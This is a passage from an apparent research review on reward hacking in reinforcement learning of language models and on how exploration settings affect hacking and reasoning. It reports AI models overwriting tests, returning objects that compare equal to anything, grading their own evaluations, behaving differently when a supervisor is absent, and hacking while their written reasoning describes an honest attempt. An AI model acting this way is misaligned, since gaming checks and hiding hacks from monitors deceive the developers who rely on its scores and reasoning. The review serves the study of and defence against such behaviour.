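A model that can find exploits may still rarely use them. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on 371 worked exploits of 13 types, then tested them on 13 other types. Both models found about 35% of the new exploits when prompted to look for them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits about 25% of the time, while Qwen3 32B did so less than 5% of the time.

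EleutherAI suspects this difference explains why its earlier reinforcement learning runs, mainly on Qwen3 8B and 14B, produced so little hacking. In an example run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of that rise came from genuine but buggy attempts at the task that passed weak tests.

However, Qwen models aren't generally resistant to hacking. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite tests without help. Every problem in those experiments had the same loophole, whereas EleutherAI used 26 exploit types, each with its own vulnerable verifier. A trick that worked on one of EleutherAI's problems would therefore often earn no reward on the next, which probably made the model slower to learn it.

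In its later fine-tuning experiment on GPT-OSS-20b, EleutherAI found that examples of some exploits can teach a model to use others. In samples from the early checkpoints, the model never used four of the test exploits. By the last checkpoint, it used them in 44% of attempts, although its training examples covered only other types. A model may therefore still learn an exploit from examples of another, even if a developer removes every example of the first.

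Descriptions of cheating seem to encourage it less than examples do. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained models on about 70,000 invented news articles, research papers and blog posts describing three ways to fool a coding test. This UK AI Security Institute study replicated an earlier Anthropic experiment. The documents taught the models about the exploits but mostly did not make them cheat more. During subsequent reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 7B and 32B learned to hack, while GPT-OSS 20B and 120B did not.

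This study also gives some support to limiting exploration. The Olmo models apparently did not use what they had read until Golechha and colleagues widened exploration by drawing more rollouts per prompt and raising the upper clipping limit. They mention this as a practical difficulty and do not report a controlled comparison, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

Limiting the distance from the starting model did less to prevent hacking when the prompt described the exploits. The team told the models not to use these exploits and tried KL penalty coefficients (β) of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four models learned to hack under most of these settings.

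*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on large-scale reinforcement learning, describes coding agents that looked up the published fix for a bug instead of working it out. Cautious sampling would do little to suppress this, because looking up a fix is an ordinary programming habit. The model's developers wrote examples in which the model reconsiders such a step and continues honestly, then added them to *mid-training*, a stage before reinforcement learning. They say this improved the model's alignment but give no separate figure for its effect.

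### Research agents that cheat without further training

Models can also cheat after training, on tasks they weren't trained on. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models one attempt at each of 38 research tasks. They asked the models to reach a pass mark and neither encouraged nor forbade cheating. All runs used temperature 0, the least random setting, but the models still produced 105 hacks, and every model hacked at least three tasks.

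The rate was 30.5% on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% on narrower ones, such as making an encryption or image-blurring program faster. The open-ended tasks often gave the agent some control over its own evaluation. In one, the agent had to write the evaluation that would certify a model, and every agent that ran this task graded its own work.

The agents explored within a single attempt by reading files, running the scoring program and revising their work. Huang and colleagues could identify a starting point for 51 hacks, and the median was 71% of the way through the session. Of these hacks, 27 followed something the agent had noticed, such as readable test labels or a lenient scoring rule. Drawing fewer rollouts or lowering the temperature doesn't stop an agent from exploring within an attempt.

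These models had already been trained by their developers, probably including with reinforcement learning, so the hacks may come from exploration in an earlier run. The study therefore does not show that exploits can arise without any exploration, only that limiting exploration in the next run may come too late. If a policy starts with a 30% chance of hacking a task, 94% of groups of eight rollouts will contain at least one hack.

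The 30.5% figure is most relevant to agents that can see or influence how they are scored. For ordinary programming tasks, 2.9% is probably a better guide, though even that comes from tasks with deliberately weak scoring programs. We can infer little from either figure about mathematics problems with a single checked answer.

### What a policy learns before it cheats

A policy can also learn a lot about its grader before exploiting it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming-contest problems with an incomplete set of tests. The tests had three known holes. For example, a program could return an object that compares as equal to whatever the test checks it against.

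During training, the researchers repeatedly showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether limited tests would accept it, and how it might pass despite being wrong. Two judge models scored the answers. The scores passed a set threshold in this order:

| What the model could do | Training step |
|---|---|
| Assess whether a solution is correct | 27 |
| Predict whether the tests would accept it | 47 |
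| Explain how a wrong solution could pass | 103 |
| Hack in at least 25% of rollouts, over two evaluations | 164 |

The researchers also combined the three skills into one score, the share of known hacks for which the model answered all three questions well. This score crossed its threshold at about step 124, 40 steps before sustained hacking began. The score for predicting what the tests accept crossed its own threshold almost 120 steps before sustained hacking began.

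A run with few visible hacks may therefore still be unsafe. Limiting exploration might keep hacks rare while the policy keeps learning what its tests miss. But the study did not vary exploration, so it can't show whether this would happen. The policy had already produced a test-fooling solution by step 40, and it may have learned about the tests from such early exploits. The judges also scored how clear and specific the model's answers were, so part of the increase may come from better explanations.

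Knowledge of how to hack persisted after the hacking had mostly stopped. At about step 180, when the hacking rate was 40%, the researchers copied the model and trained the copy with an accurate reward. Its hacking rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its combined score barely changed. After 80 steps they restored the flawed reward, and sustained hacking returned in only 22 steps. A low hacking rate at the start of a run can therefore be misleading if the model has hacked before.

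Hacking rates also rose with model size. With the same flawed tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with a hacking rate of 8%, compared with 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. A defence may look adequate on a very small model only because the model can't find or use the exploits.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend in a much larger system. They took several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each, using a different set of invented documents for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as the user, preferred ordinary loops. The other set reversed these preferences.

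If a model's coding style depends on what it believes the grader rewards, the two copies should write different code. This difference tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, but it stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other. Højmark and colleagues distinguish this sensitivity from reward hacking, and neither way of writing a loop is cheating. But a policy that follows its grader this closely would be quicker to use a loophole once it learned of one.

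Limiting exploration can also make hacking harder to detect. In Golechha and colleagues' experiments, with the penalty set to β = 0.02, the Olmo 32B model more often hacked while its written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. Without the penalty, it more often wrote openly about the hack. A developer who checks the reasoning for cheating could therefore mistake the penalised run for one without hacking.

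### When the policy gets stuck on an exploit

Limiting exploration might also cause hacking, if the policy finds an exploit early and never samples the intended behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, report this pattern in text versions of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017. The model sees a map made of text characters and moves up, down, left or right. Training uses only the *observed reward*, but a separate *hidden reward* measures what the puzzle's designers wanted.

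In the Boat Race puzzle, the designers want the agent to complete laps, but it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The agent can exploit this by stepping back and forth over one arrow. In Absent Supervisor, the shortest route crosses a tile that costs the agent reward only when a supervisor is present. The hidden reward counts crossing the tile as a violation whether or not the supervisor is there.

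Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The table compares some of the results with those of Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that they tested but did not train on the puzzles.

| Puzzle | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | Qwen2.5-14B before training | −35 | −29 |
| Boat Race | Qwen2.5-7B and 14B after training | about 22 | near 0 |
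| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24 | 48 |
| Absent Supervisor | Qwen2.5-14B before training | −62.5 | −62.5 |
| Absent Supervisor | Qwen2.5-7B after training, two of three runs | about 25 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | Qwen2.5-14B after training | about 40 | about 25 |

The untrained Qwen2.5 models scored poorly on both observed and hidden reward, and observed reward rose well above hidden reward only after training. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this gap to a failure of exploration. The models can use the map well enough to find a nearby reward almost immediately, GRPO reinforces that behaviour, and the policy never samples a complete lap.

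Their search was narrow, with four rollouts per group and a KL penalty of 0.01. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of rollouts would appear at least once in about 4% of groups of four, compared with 47% of groups of 64.

But the rewards may explain much of the result. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps in Boat Race and earned an observed reward of 24, barely more than the 22 that the trained models earned by stepping back and forth. Even if a policy had sampled a lap, the small difference in reward would have done little to shift it towards completing laps. In Absent Supervisor, the 14B model's observed reward was already close to the estimated maximum of 40. The observed reward favours the shortcut when the supervisor is absent, so wider exploration would not lead the policy away from it.

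The clearest example of a policy getting stuck is a puzzle called Island Navigation. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode and avoided the penalty for taking more steps. Better exploration would have earned them more reward, since reaching the goal earns about 45, and one run of the 14B model learned to do so. But walking into the water isn't a reward hack, because it scores badly on the observed reward, which is the same as the hidden reward here.

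Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies, and none worked. In Absent Supervisor, a prompt that encouraged the model to visit unexplored areas delayed the exploit but did not prevent it. Showing the model its last ten moves instead of two made no difference. Giving credit to individual moves instead of whole episodes did not help either, because the model had not sampled the better moves that such credit would reinforce.

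They also tried an entropy bonus, but a weight of 0.01 had no useful effect and a weight of 0.1 made the model's output incoherent. They suggest that random variation in individual tokens is the wrong kind of exploration, because completing a lap requires the agent to stick with a different plan over many moves. They did not try larger groups, although doing so would test their explanation more directly.

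Programming problems tell the model what to do, but the prompts for these gridworld puzzles never state the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told the untrained Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22. A policy is much more likely to sample the intended behaviour at least occasionally when its prompt states the task.

Getting stuck is more plausible on very hard coding problems, where an exploit may be the only behaviour that earns reward. In Prime Intellect's difficulty experiments, the secret bonus similarly took over fastest when the legitimate score was stuck near zero. If each rollout has a 5% chance of producing an honest solution, a group of 16 will contain at least one 56% of the time, and a group of four only 19% of the time. Smaller groups would therefore more often lack an honest solution to compete with the exploit, although they would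 also contain fewer exploits. Mathematics with exact answer checking offers few shortcuts of this kind.

### Does caution before reinforcement learning backfire?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that keeping a model close to its starting point during an earlier training stage made it hack more later. They first trained Qwen3-14B with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO has its own β, which they set to 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. A higher value keeps the model closer to the reference model.

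Sahoo and colleagues then trained each version on primary-school mathematics problems, using a reward from three smaller models trained to predict which answers people prefer. They compared this reward with the share of correct answers. Their measure of hacking damage rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

They argue that a higher β makes the policy's answers less varied and concentrates them where the reward models disagree and are easier to exploit. Their own measurements give this explanation little support. Policy entropy after DPO was almost identical in all three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82, and it rose slightly in the most conservative one during the later training. In their appendix proof, they conclude that entropy does not fall as β rises, the opposite of what they set out to prove.

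The damage figures are also weak evidence. There was only one figure for each of the three values of β, and three unrelated numbers come out in increasing order by chance one time in six. The KL penalty in the second stage also grew with β, so the experiment can't separate the effects of caution in the two stages.

Another problem with the damage measure is that it divides the reward and the accuracy by their starting values before adding up the periods when the reward is ahead. In the run with the lowest β, the gap between them swung to about −3 million, most likely because the measured accuracy started at zero. Such a large negative gap means that accuracy had grown far more than the reward relative to its starting value, which is not a sign of hacking.

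Even if this result held up, it would apply mainly to training with learned reward models. It would have little relevance to mathematics with exact answer checking, where there is no reward model to exploit, or to code scored by tests. Testing the idea properly would require several runs at each β, with the same KL penalty in the later stage.

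## What broad exploration adds to reasoning

The third premise is that limiting exploration sacrifices only a tolerable amount of improvement in reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics with exact answer checking, where a model has little to exploit, so changes in accuracy mostly reflect reasoning. A model can apparently lose much of its random variation in wording with little harm to its reasoning. Losing the ability to try different methods does more harm, especially on hard problems and when the model gets many attempts.

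### Why reinforcement narrows the policy

Suppose a policy reaches a point in a solution where it continues with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. The entropy of that choice is

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33

An even choice would have an entropy of 0.69, and a certain one would have zero. Training changes the *logits*, the raw scores the model converts into probabilities. Reinforcement narrows the policy when it rewards what the policy already prefers. If A leads to correct answers more often and an update raises its logit by 0.5, A's probability rises to 94% and the entropy falls to 0.24. If B is the better choice and its logit rises by 0.5 instead, A's probability falls to 85% and the entropy rises to 0.43.

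Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express this as a formula for small updates:

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log-probability of a token, change in its logit)

The covariance is positive when likely tokens gain probability and unlikely ones lose it. This is usually the case because a pretrained model's confident answers are more often right. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on easy problems than on hard ones. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) checked the formula on 11 training runs, and it predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 intervals between checkpoints.

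Sampling adds a feedback loop. If two methods solve a problem equally well but the policy uses one of them in seven out of eight rollouts, that method receives seven times as many rewards, so it becomes more common and receives even more. The other method can become rare this way even though it works just as well. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the same loop in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* and point out that it continues after the model's total chance of success has stopped growing.

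A narrow policy learns slowly because GRPO gets no signal from a group whose rewards are all equal. If a policy solves a problem half the time and makes eight independent attempts per group, more than 99% of groups contain both successes and failures. A policy that always writes the same response gets equal rewards in every group, so it learns nothing from that problem even if a better method exists.

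### The trade between entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so the last two-thirds of training added very little accuracy.

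They found that one curve described the relation in all their runs:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and its training data. exp(H) is roughly the number of tokens the policy is choosing between. It equals 2 for an even choice between two tokens and 1 when the policy is certain. The formula therefore gives a maximum accuracy of b − a, reached at H = 0. With the invented values a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, accuracy would be 31% at an entropy of 0.5, 47% at 0.1, and at most 50%.

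The formula predicted the Qwen2.5 models' final accuracy from their first 36 training steps, with an average error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in coding. Changing the training algorithm from GRPO to either of two alternatives did not change the curve.

But the formula doesn't show that low entropy harms reasoning. Taken literally, it gives the highest accuracy at the lowest entropy. It describes runs without intervention, in which entropy was used up as accuracy rose, and accuracy then stalled. It doesn't show whether accuracy would climb further if entropy were kept up. Cui and colleagues also warned that other models and training data had shown different patterns.

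Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They added an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its level before training. Entropy dipped, recovered and then fluctuated around that level, while accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and overtook an ordinary run whose entropy had collapsed. A model can therefore improve without using up its entropy, and the ceiling comes from the usual way of training. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) makes a similar point and links the collapse to a bias in how advantages are distributed.

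Jin and colleagues also measured how well entropy tracked performance during training. In the table, 1 means the two rise and fall together, −1 means they move in opposite directions, and 0 means no relation. Pass@64 is the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct.

| Benchmark | Correlation with average accuracy | Correlation with pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
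| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva Math | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

Entropy is a poor predictor of average accuracy in mathematics. Its correlation with pass@64 is more consistent, as it is positive on all five mathematics benchmarks and around 0.5 on three of them. Entropy seems to be more closely related to how many problems the model can solve given many attempts than to how often a single attempt is correct. The strong negative correlation for programming may mean only that entropy fell while programming scores rose during the same run.

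Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the methods' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. One of the methods, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its 7B model still solved 71.0% of MATH500 problems on the first try, compared with 71.8% for GRPO.

### Keeping entropy up on purpose

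The most direct remedy for entropy collapse is an entropy bonus, but its weight is hard to set. Cui and colleagues found that weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 barely changed entropy, while 0.01 made it explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy steady, but accuracy was no better than in other runs.

In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) had even less room for error in choosing the weight. On a 7B mathematics model, entropy still sank towards zero with a weight of 0.0001, while with 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01 it eventually shot up and the model collapsed. Yet in an earlier experiment with a different starting model, 0.005 had prevented entropy collapse and produced better test results than 0.001. The training problems mattered too. With the weight fixed at 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another.

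He and colleagues therefore adjusted the weight during training, raising it by 0.005 after each step if entropy was below a target of 0.2 and lowering it by 0.005 if entropy was above. They tested this on a run with four updates per batch of rollouts, which had collapsed without a bonus. The adjustment prevented the collapse and improved test accuracy, although entropy remained unstable. Even without a bonus, making only one update per batch slowed the collapse and gave better final results than making two or four.

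Their temperature experiment is more directly relevant to limiting exploration as a defence. They trained two versions of an early 32B model, one with rollouts sampled at temperature 0.6 and one at 1.0, and evaluated both at 0.6. The version trained at 0.6 learned more slowly and stalled, while the version trained at 1.0 kept more room to improve. The lower temperature, which is better at keeping a model from finding a rare exploit, can therefore also hold back its reasoning.

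*DAPO*'s wider clipping range is another way to keep entropy up, but results with its upper limit of 28% vary. Jin and colleagues found that it prevented entropy collapse and increased entropy. In experiments by He and colleagues, limits of 25% and 26.5% improved test accuracy, while 28% made entropy rise sharply and brought no improvement. Cui and colleagues found that the 28% limit helped early in training, but their runs later became unstable.

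Cui and colleagues had more success with two methods that act only on the tokens responsible for most of the narrowing. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average covariance was 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 for the top 0.02%. Clip-Cov excludes 0.02% of tokens from the update, chosen at random from those with high covariance. KL-Cov penalises changes in the policy on the tokens with the highest covariance, which are the top 0.2% in the 7B model and the top 0.02% in the 32B model. The penalty measures change from the policy that generated the current rollouts, so it does not tie the model to its starting point. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

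| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a 28% upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

In these results, letting the policy narrow lowered scores by roughly 2 points for the 7B model and 6 points for the 32B model. The loss was largest on hard problems. On AIME 2024, the 32B model scored 21.8% with GRPO and 36.8% with KL-Cov. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a small loss on a small model may not stay small on a large one. These losses are also only indirect evidence about deliberate restraint, since GRPO narrows the policy without anyone intending it. A developer who restrained exploration further would start from GRPO's scores and might lose more.

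Such a small share of tokens may matter because those tokens tend to mark decisions. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy was higher at words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however". Models also tended to check their work and correct errors where entropy was high. This is a correlation, and the model may be uncertain because it is struggling, which is when checking is useful. Yu and colleagues found that failed responses generally had higher entropy than successful ones to the same question, with a statistically clear difference in 10 of 12 trained models. Raising entropy everywhere would therefore encourage confusion as well as self-correction, which may be why plain bonuses do so little.

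### More rollouts per prompt

Drawing more rollouts per prompt also helps reasoning, apparently through a different mechanism. He et al. compared groups of 4, 8 and 16 rollouts on a 7B model. Larger groups gave better test accuracy, but entropy changed in almost the same way in all three runs. The benefit probably came from finding rare successes more often and comparing them with a more reliable group average. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* reports that larger groups also made training steadier.

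However, the runs with groups of 4, 8 and 16 used 16, 32 and 64 graphics processors respectively, for about the same number of hours. The runs with the largest groups therefore used about four times as much computing power as those with the smallest. If the number of rollouts per step is fixed, larger groups also mean fewer prompts, and at some point the loss of prompts outweighs the benefit of larger groups.

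A simplified calculation shows where. Let N be the number of rollouts per step and G the group size, so that each step covers N/G prompts. The noise in the update is then approximately

(G·P + S + C/(G − 1)) / N

P is how much the ideal update differs from one prompt to another, S is ordinary sampling noise, and C is the extra noise from estimating a group's average from few rollouts. Larger groups shrink the contribution from C but increase the contribution from P. The noise is lowest when the group size, G, is 1 + √(C/P). If C is 49 times P, the best group size is 8. Compared with that, the parts of the noise that depend on G are about 30% higher with groups of 4 or 16, and more than four times as high with groups of 64.

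The formula for the best group size does not include N, so a developer with a larger budget should add prompts and keep the group size the same. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion with a fuller analysis in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They prove that the best group size depends on the training data and the model but not on the training budget, and their experiments support this. If the total number of rollouts is fixed, accuracy should therefore rise with group size up to an optimum and then fall.

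Reducing the group size would then do little harm to capability, or even improve it, when the groups are larger than optimal. But it wouldn't protect much against an exploit that works on every problem, such as overwriting the tests. A step with 64 prompts and 4 rollouts each has as many chances to find that exploit as a step with 16 prompts and 16 rollouts each. Only reducing the total number of rollouts would delay its discovery.

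Smaller groups weaken the reinforcement of a lone exploit, but they weaken the reinforcement of a lone correct solution just as much. In *SimHack*, more rollouts per prompt made hacking start earlier, and the same effect is what makes larger groups useful for reasoning.

### Does RLVR find new reasoning?

Restraint would be cheaper if RLVR only made a model more reliable at what it could already do. The policy would then have no need to find rare methods, and cautious sampling would be enough to strengthen the common ones. This is the *sharpening* view of RLVR. Its main evidence is pass@k, the general form of pass@64. The formula is the same as for discovering an exploit, except that p is now the chance of solving the problem:

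1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k at large k measures how many problems a model can solve at all. A model that solves each of two problems 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of 96%. If training raises one success rate to 60% and lowers the other to 0.1%, pass@1 rises to 30%, but pass@64 falls to 53% because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 64 attempts.

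Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025 and argued that RLVR does not take reasoning beyond the base model. Several results from 2026 fit the pattern. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, and Yu and colleagues trained the general Qwen2.5 models the same way. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on this kind of training, covers Qwen3-14B.

| Model and test | One attempt, before → after | Many attempts, before → after |
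|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 64.5% → 77.5% | 96.2% → 93.0% (k = 256) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 7.4% → 10.8% | 53.3% → 46.7% (k = 256) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 48.6% → 63.8% | 92.8% → 93.0% (k = 64) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 36.0% → 71.8% | 94.8% → 93.0% (k = 64) |
| Qwen3-14B | up 2.1 points | 66.7% → 63.3% (k = 64) |

Some of these drops represent very few problems. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the fall from 53.3% to 46.7% is a loss of two. The Qwen3-14B figures also fit a 30-problem test, and if that was the size, the drop is one problem. The drop on MATH-500 is more convincing, at 16 problems out of 500.

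The large gains on one attempt should also be interpreted with caution. Chen and colleagues found that the base model scored higher on every benchmark when a correct answer was accepted anywhere in the response, rather than only where the grader expects it. They conclude that short RLVR runs partly teach the model how to present an answer. A restrained policy could probably learn this too, since it doesn't require a rare idea.

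Pass@k sometimes rises during training. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that accuracy on the first try rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still argue that training sharpened existing abilities, because the base model could already solve most of the problems in 256 attempts, but this does not explain the extra 2.4 points. Their other evidence comes from *probes*, simple classifiers that predict reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity. The probes were about equally accurate at all 13 checkpoints, so the model did not seem to get better at representing mistakes. But a model could learn a new method without getting better at this.

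Chen and colleagues offer a good explanation of how a model can learn new reasoning while its pass@k falls. In their main run, between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During the same training, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more problems went from solvable to unsolvable.

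Chance could account for some of the newly solved problems. A problem that the model solves 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and might be solved in the next 256 without any learning. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the current policy had failed in all eight rollouts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's level on hard benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256.

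The formula for pass@k explains this. A problem solved once in eight rollouts has an estimated success rate of 12.5%, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 100%. Further training on it cannot increase the number of problems the model can solve in 256 attempts, but it still narrows the policy. Standard GRPO trains only on such problems, because a group with no successes has zero advantage. Chen and colleagues instead gave every failed rollout a negative reward, so training pushed the policy away from the wrong answers it had tried.

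They built this idea into a method that concentrates on problems the policy rarely or never solves. On AIME 2025, the method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or from 16 problems to 19. On MATH-500, its pass@1 was 75.6%, two points below GRPO's, so the extra breadth still came with some loss of reliability on the first attempt.

The effect of RLVR also depends on the training that came before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared reinforcement learning before and after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same questions. After fine-tuning, reinforcement learning mainly sharpened the policy. When it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. The paper suggests that the results differed because the fine-tuned model had already seen the solutions, while the model without fine-tuning had to discover its own.

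*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary RLVR mostly reweights what the policy already samples, and that search or examples from another model can supply what it lacks. This is a fair description of the standard recipe, but Chen and colleagues' results show that it isn't a fixed limit. The standard recipe also makes some discoveries on problems at the edge of the model's ability.

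Those problems also carry the greatest risk of reward hacking, as the runs on hard problems in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* suggest. In an environment with loopholes, concentrating on unsolved problems could therefore bring out exploits along with new reasoning, though none of the pass@k studies measured hacking.

### Different wording and different methods

Entropy is a poor measure of useful exploration because it combines different kinds of variety. Two solutions may differ only in whether they use "so" or "thus", or one may use algebra and the other geometry. Both differences raise entropy, but only the second gives the model another method to try if the first fails.

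Yu and colleagues separate these kinds of variety. They first divide the entropy of whole responses by outcome:

total entropy = uncertainty about success + p × entropy of successes + (1 − p) × entropy of failures

Here p is the share of responses that succeed. Among successful responses with valid reasoning, they then separate the variety of methods from the variety within each method. Entropy can therefore fall because the model makes fewer kinds of mistake, settles on one way of writing, or stops using a correct method, and only the last removes a way of solving problems.

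To measure it, they grouped valid solutions by method and calculated the effective number of methods, exp(H), where H is now the entropy over methods. Two equally common methods give a value of 2. If training shifts their shares to 90% and 10%, the value falls to 1.38, so the model retains 69% of its variety. All the trained models they could assess lost some variety, with the 3B models retaining 83.7% to 99.9% and the 7B models retaining 85.9% to 96.2%.

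Models that retained more methods also tended to have a higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 at 3B and 1.00 at 7B. These correlations are suggestive at best, because they cover only six training methods at 3B and five at 7B, with one run each. The clearest example is GTPO, which drove entropy close to zero and retained the fewest methods at both sizes. Its first-attempt accuracy was within three points of GRPO's, but its pass@64 was 85.6% against GRPO's 93.0% at 3B, and 89.6% against 93.0% at 7B.

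Losing variety of wording seems to matter much less. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) examined a model that had become very repetitive after reinforcement learning. Sixteen responses to an AIME problem had 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model. Most began with "Alright, I have this problem". The researchers then let the base model write the responses but replaced a small fraction of its token choices with those of the trained model. This kept most of the gain in accuracy, and pass@256 was higher than for the trained model. The gain therefore did not require most of the narrowing.

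The exploration that matters for reasoning is the ability to try a different method and stay with it for many steps. Random variation in individual tokens is a weak substitute, which is consistent with the failure of entropy bonuses in Çağatan and Zhao's gridworlds. Removing only this variation would do little harm to capability, but it would offer little protection against exploits that the policy already samples readily. Overwriting the tests is itself a different method for getting a program accepted, so a policy that keeps trying new methods will also keep finding exploits of this kind.

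## The price of keeping the model close to where it started

A KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from the reference model, so it can keep a rare exploit rare even after training has begun to reward it. In studies that measured hacking and accuracy in the same runs, a strong enough penalty could stop hacking completely, but it often stopped much of the learning too. In one small experiment, it also brought back exploits that ordinary training had been removing.

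### The best policy under a penalty

For a single prompt, a penalised run maximises

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives response y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the same response, and r(y) is the reward. The expression is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence.

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. The quantity r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must therefore be the same for every response, and solving for π(y) gives

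π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means that the values still need scaling to add up to 1. The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. Two responses with the same reward get the same factor, so the odds between them are the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β.

Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, exploits the verifier 2% of the time and fails otherwise. Correct answers and exploits receive a reward of 1, and failures receive 0. At β = 0.1, the factor for an accepted response is exp(10), or about 22,000, which leaves almost no probability for failures. At β = 1, the factor is only 2.7.

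| Policy | Correct | Exploit | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 2% | 78% |
| β = 1 | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| β = 0.3 | 81% | 8% | 11% |
| β = 0.1 | 91% | 9% | 0.02% |

Every row has ten correct answers for each exploit. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers the exploit rate by about five percentage points and the rate of correct answers by about 51. Even an infinitely strong penalty leaves the exploit rate at its original 2%.

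Results are worse on hard problems. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time and hacks the reward 2% of the time. With a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model, the trained model hacks the reward in two-thirds of its responses. With a strong penalty, both behaviours stay rare, so the model mostly fails.

The penalty acts more selectively against exploits when they score higher than honest answers, as they can with a judge model. If an exploit earns d more reward than the correct answer, its odds against that answer grow by a factor of exp(d/β). With d = 0.2, that factor is 7.4 under a weak penalty (β = 0.1) and 1.2 under a strong one (β = 1). A model that started with ten correct answers per exploit would end up with about 1.4 under the weak penalty and about eight under the strong one.

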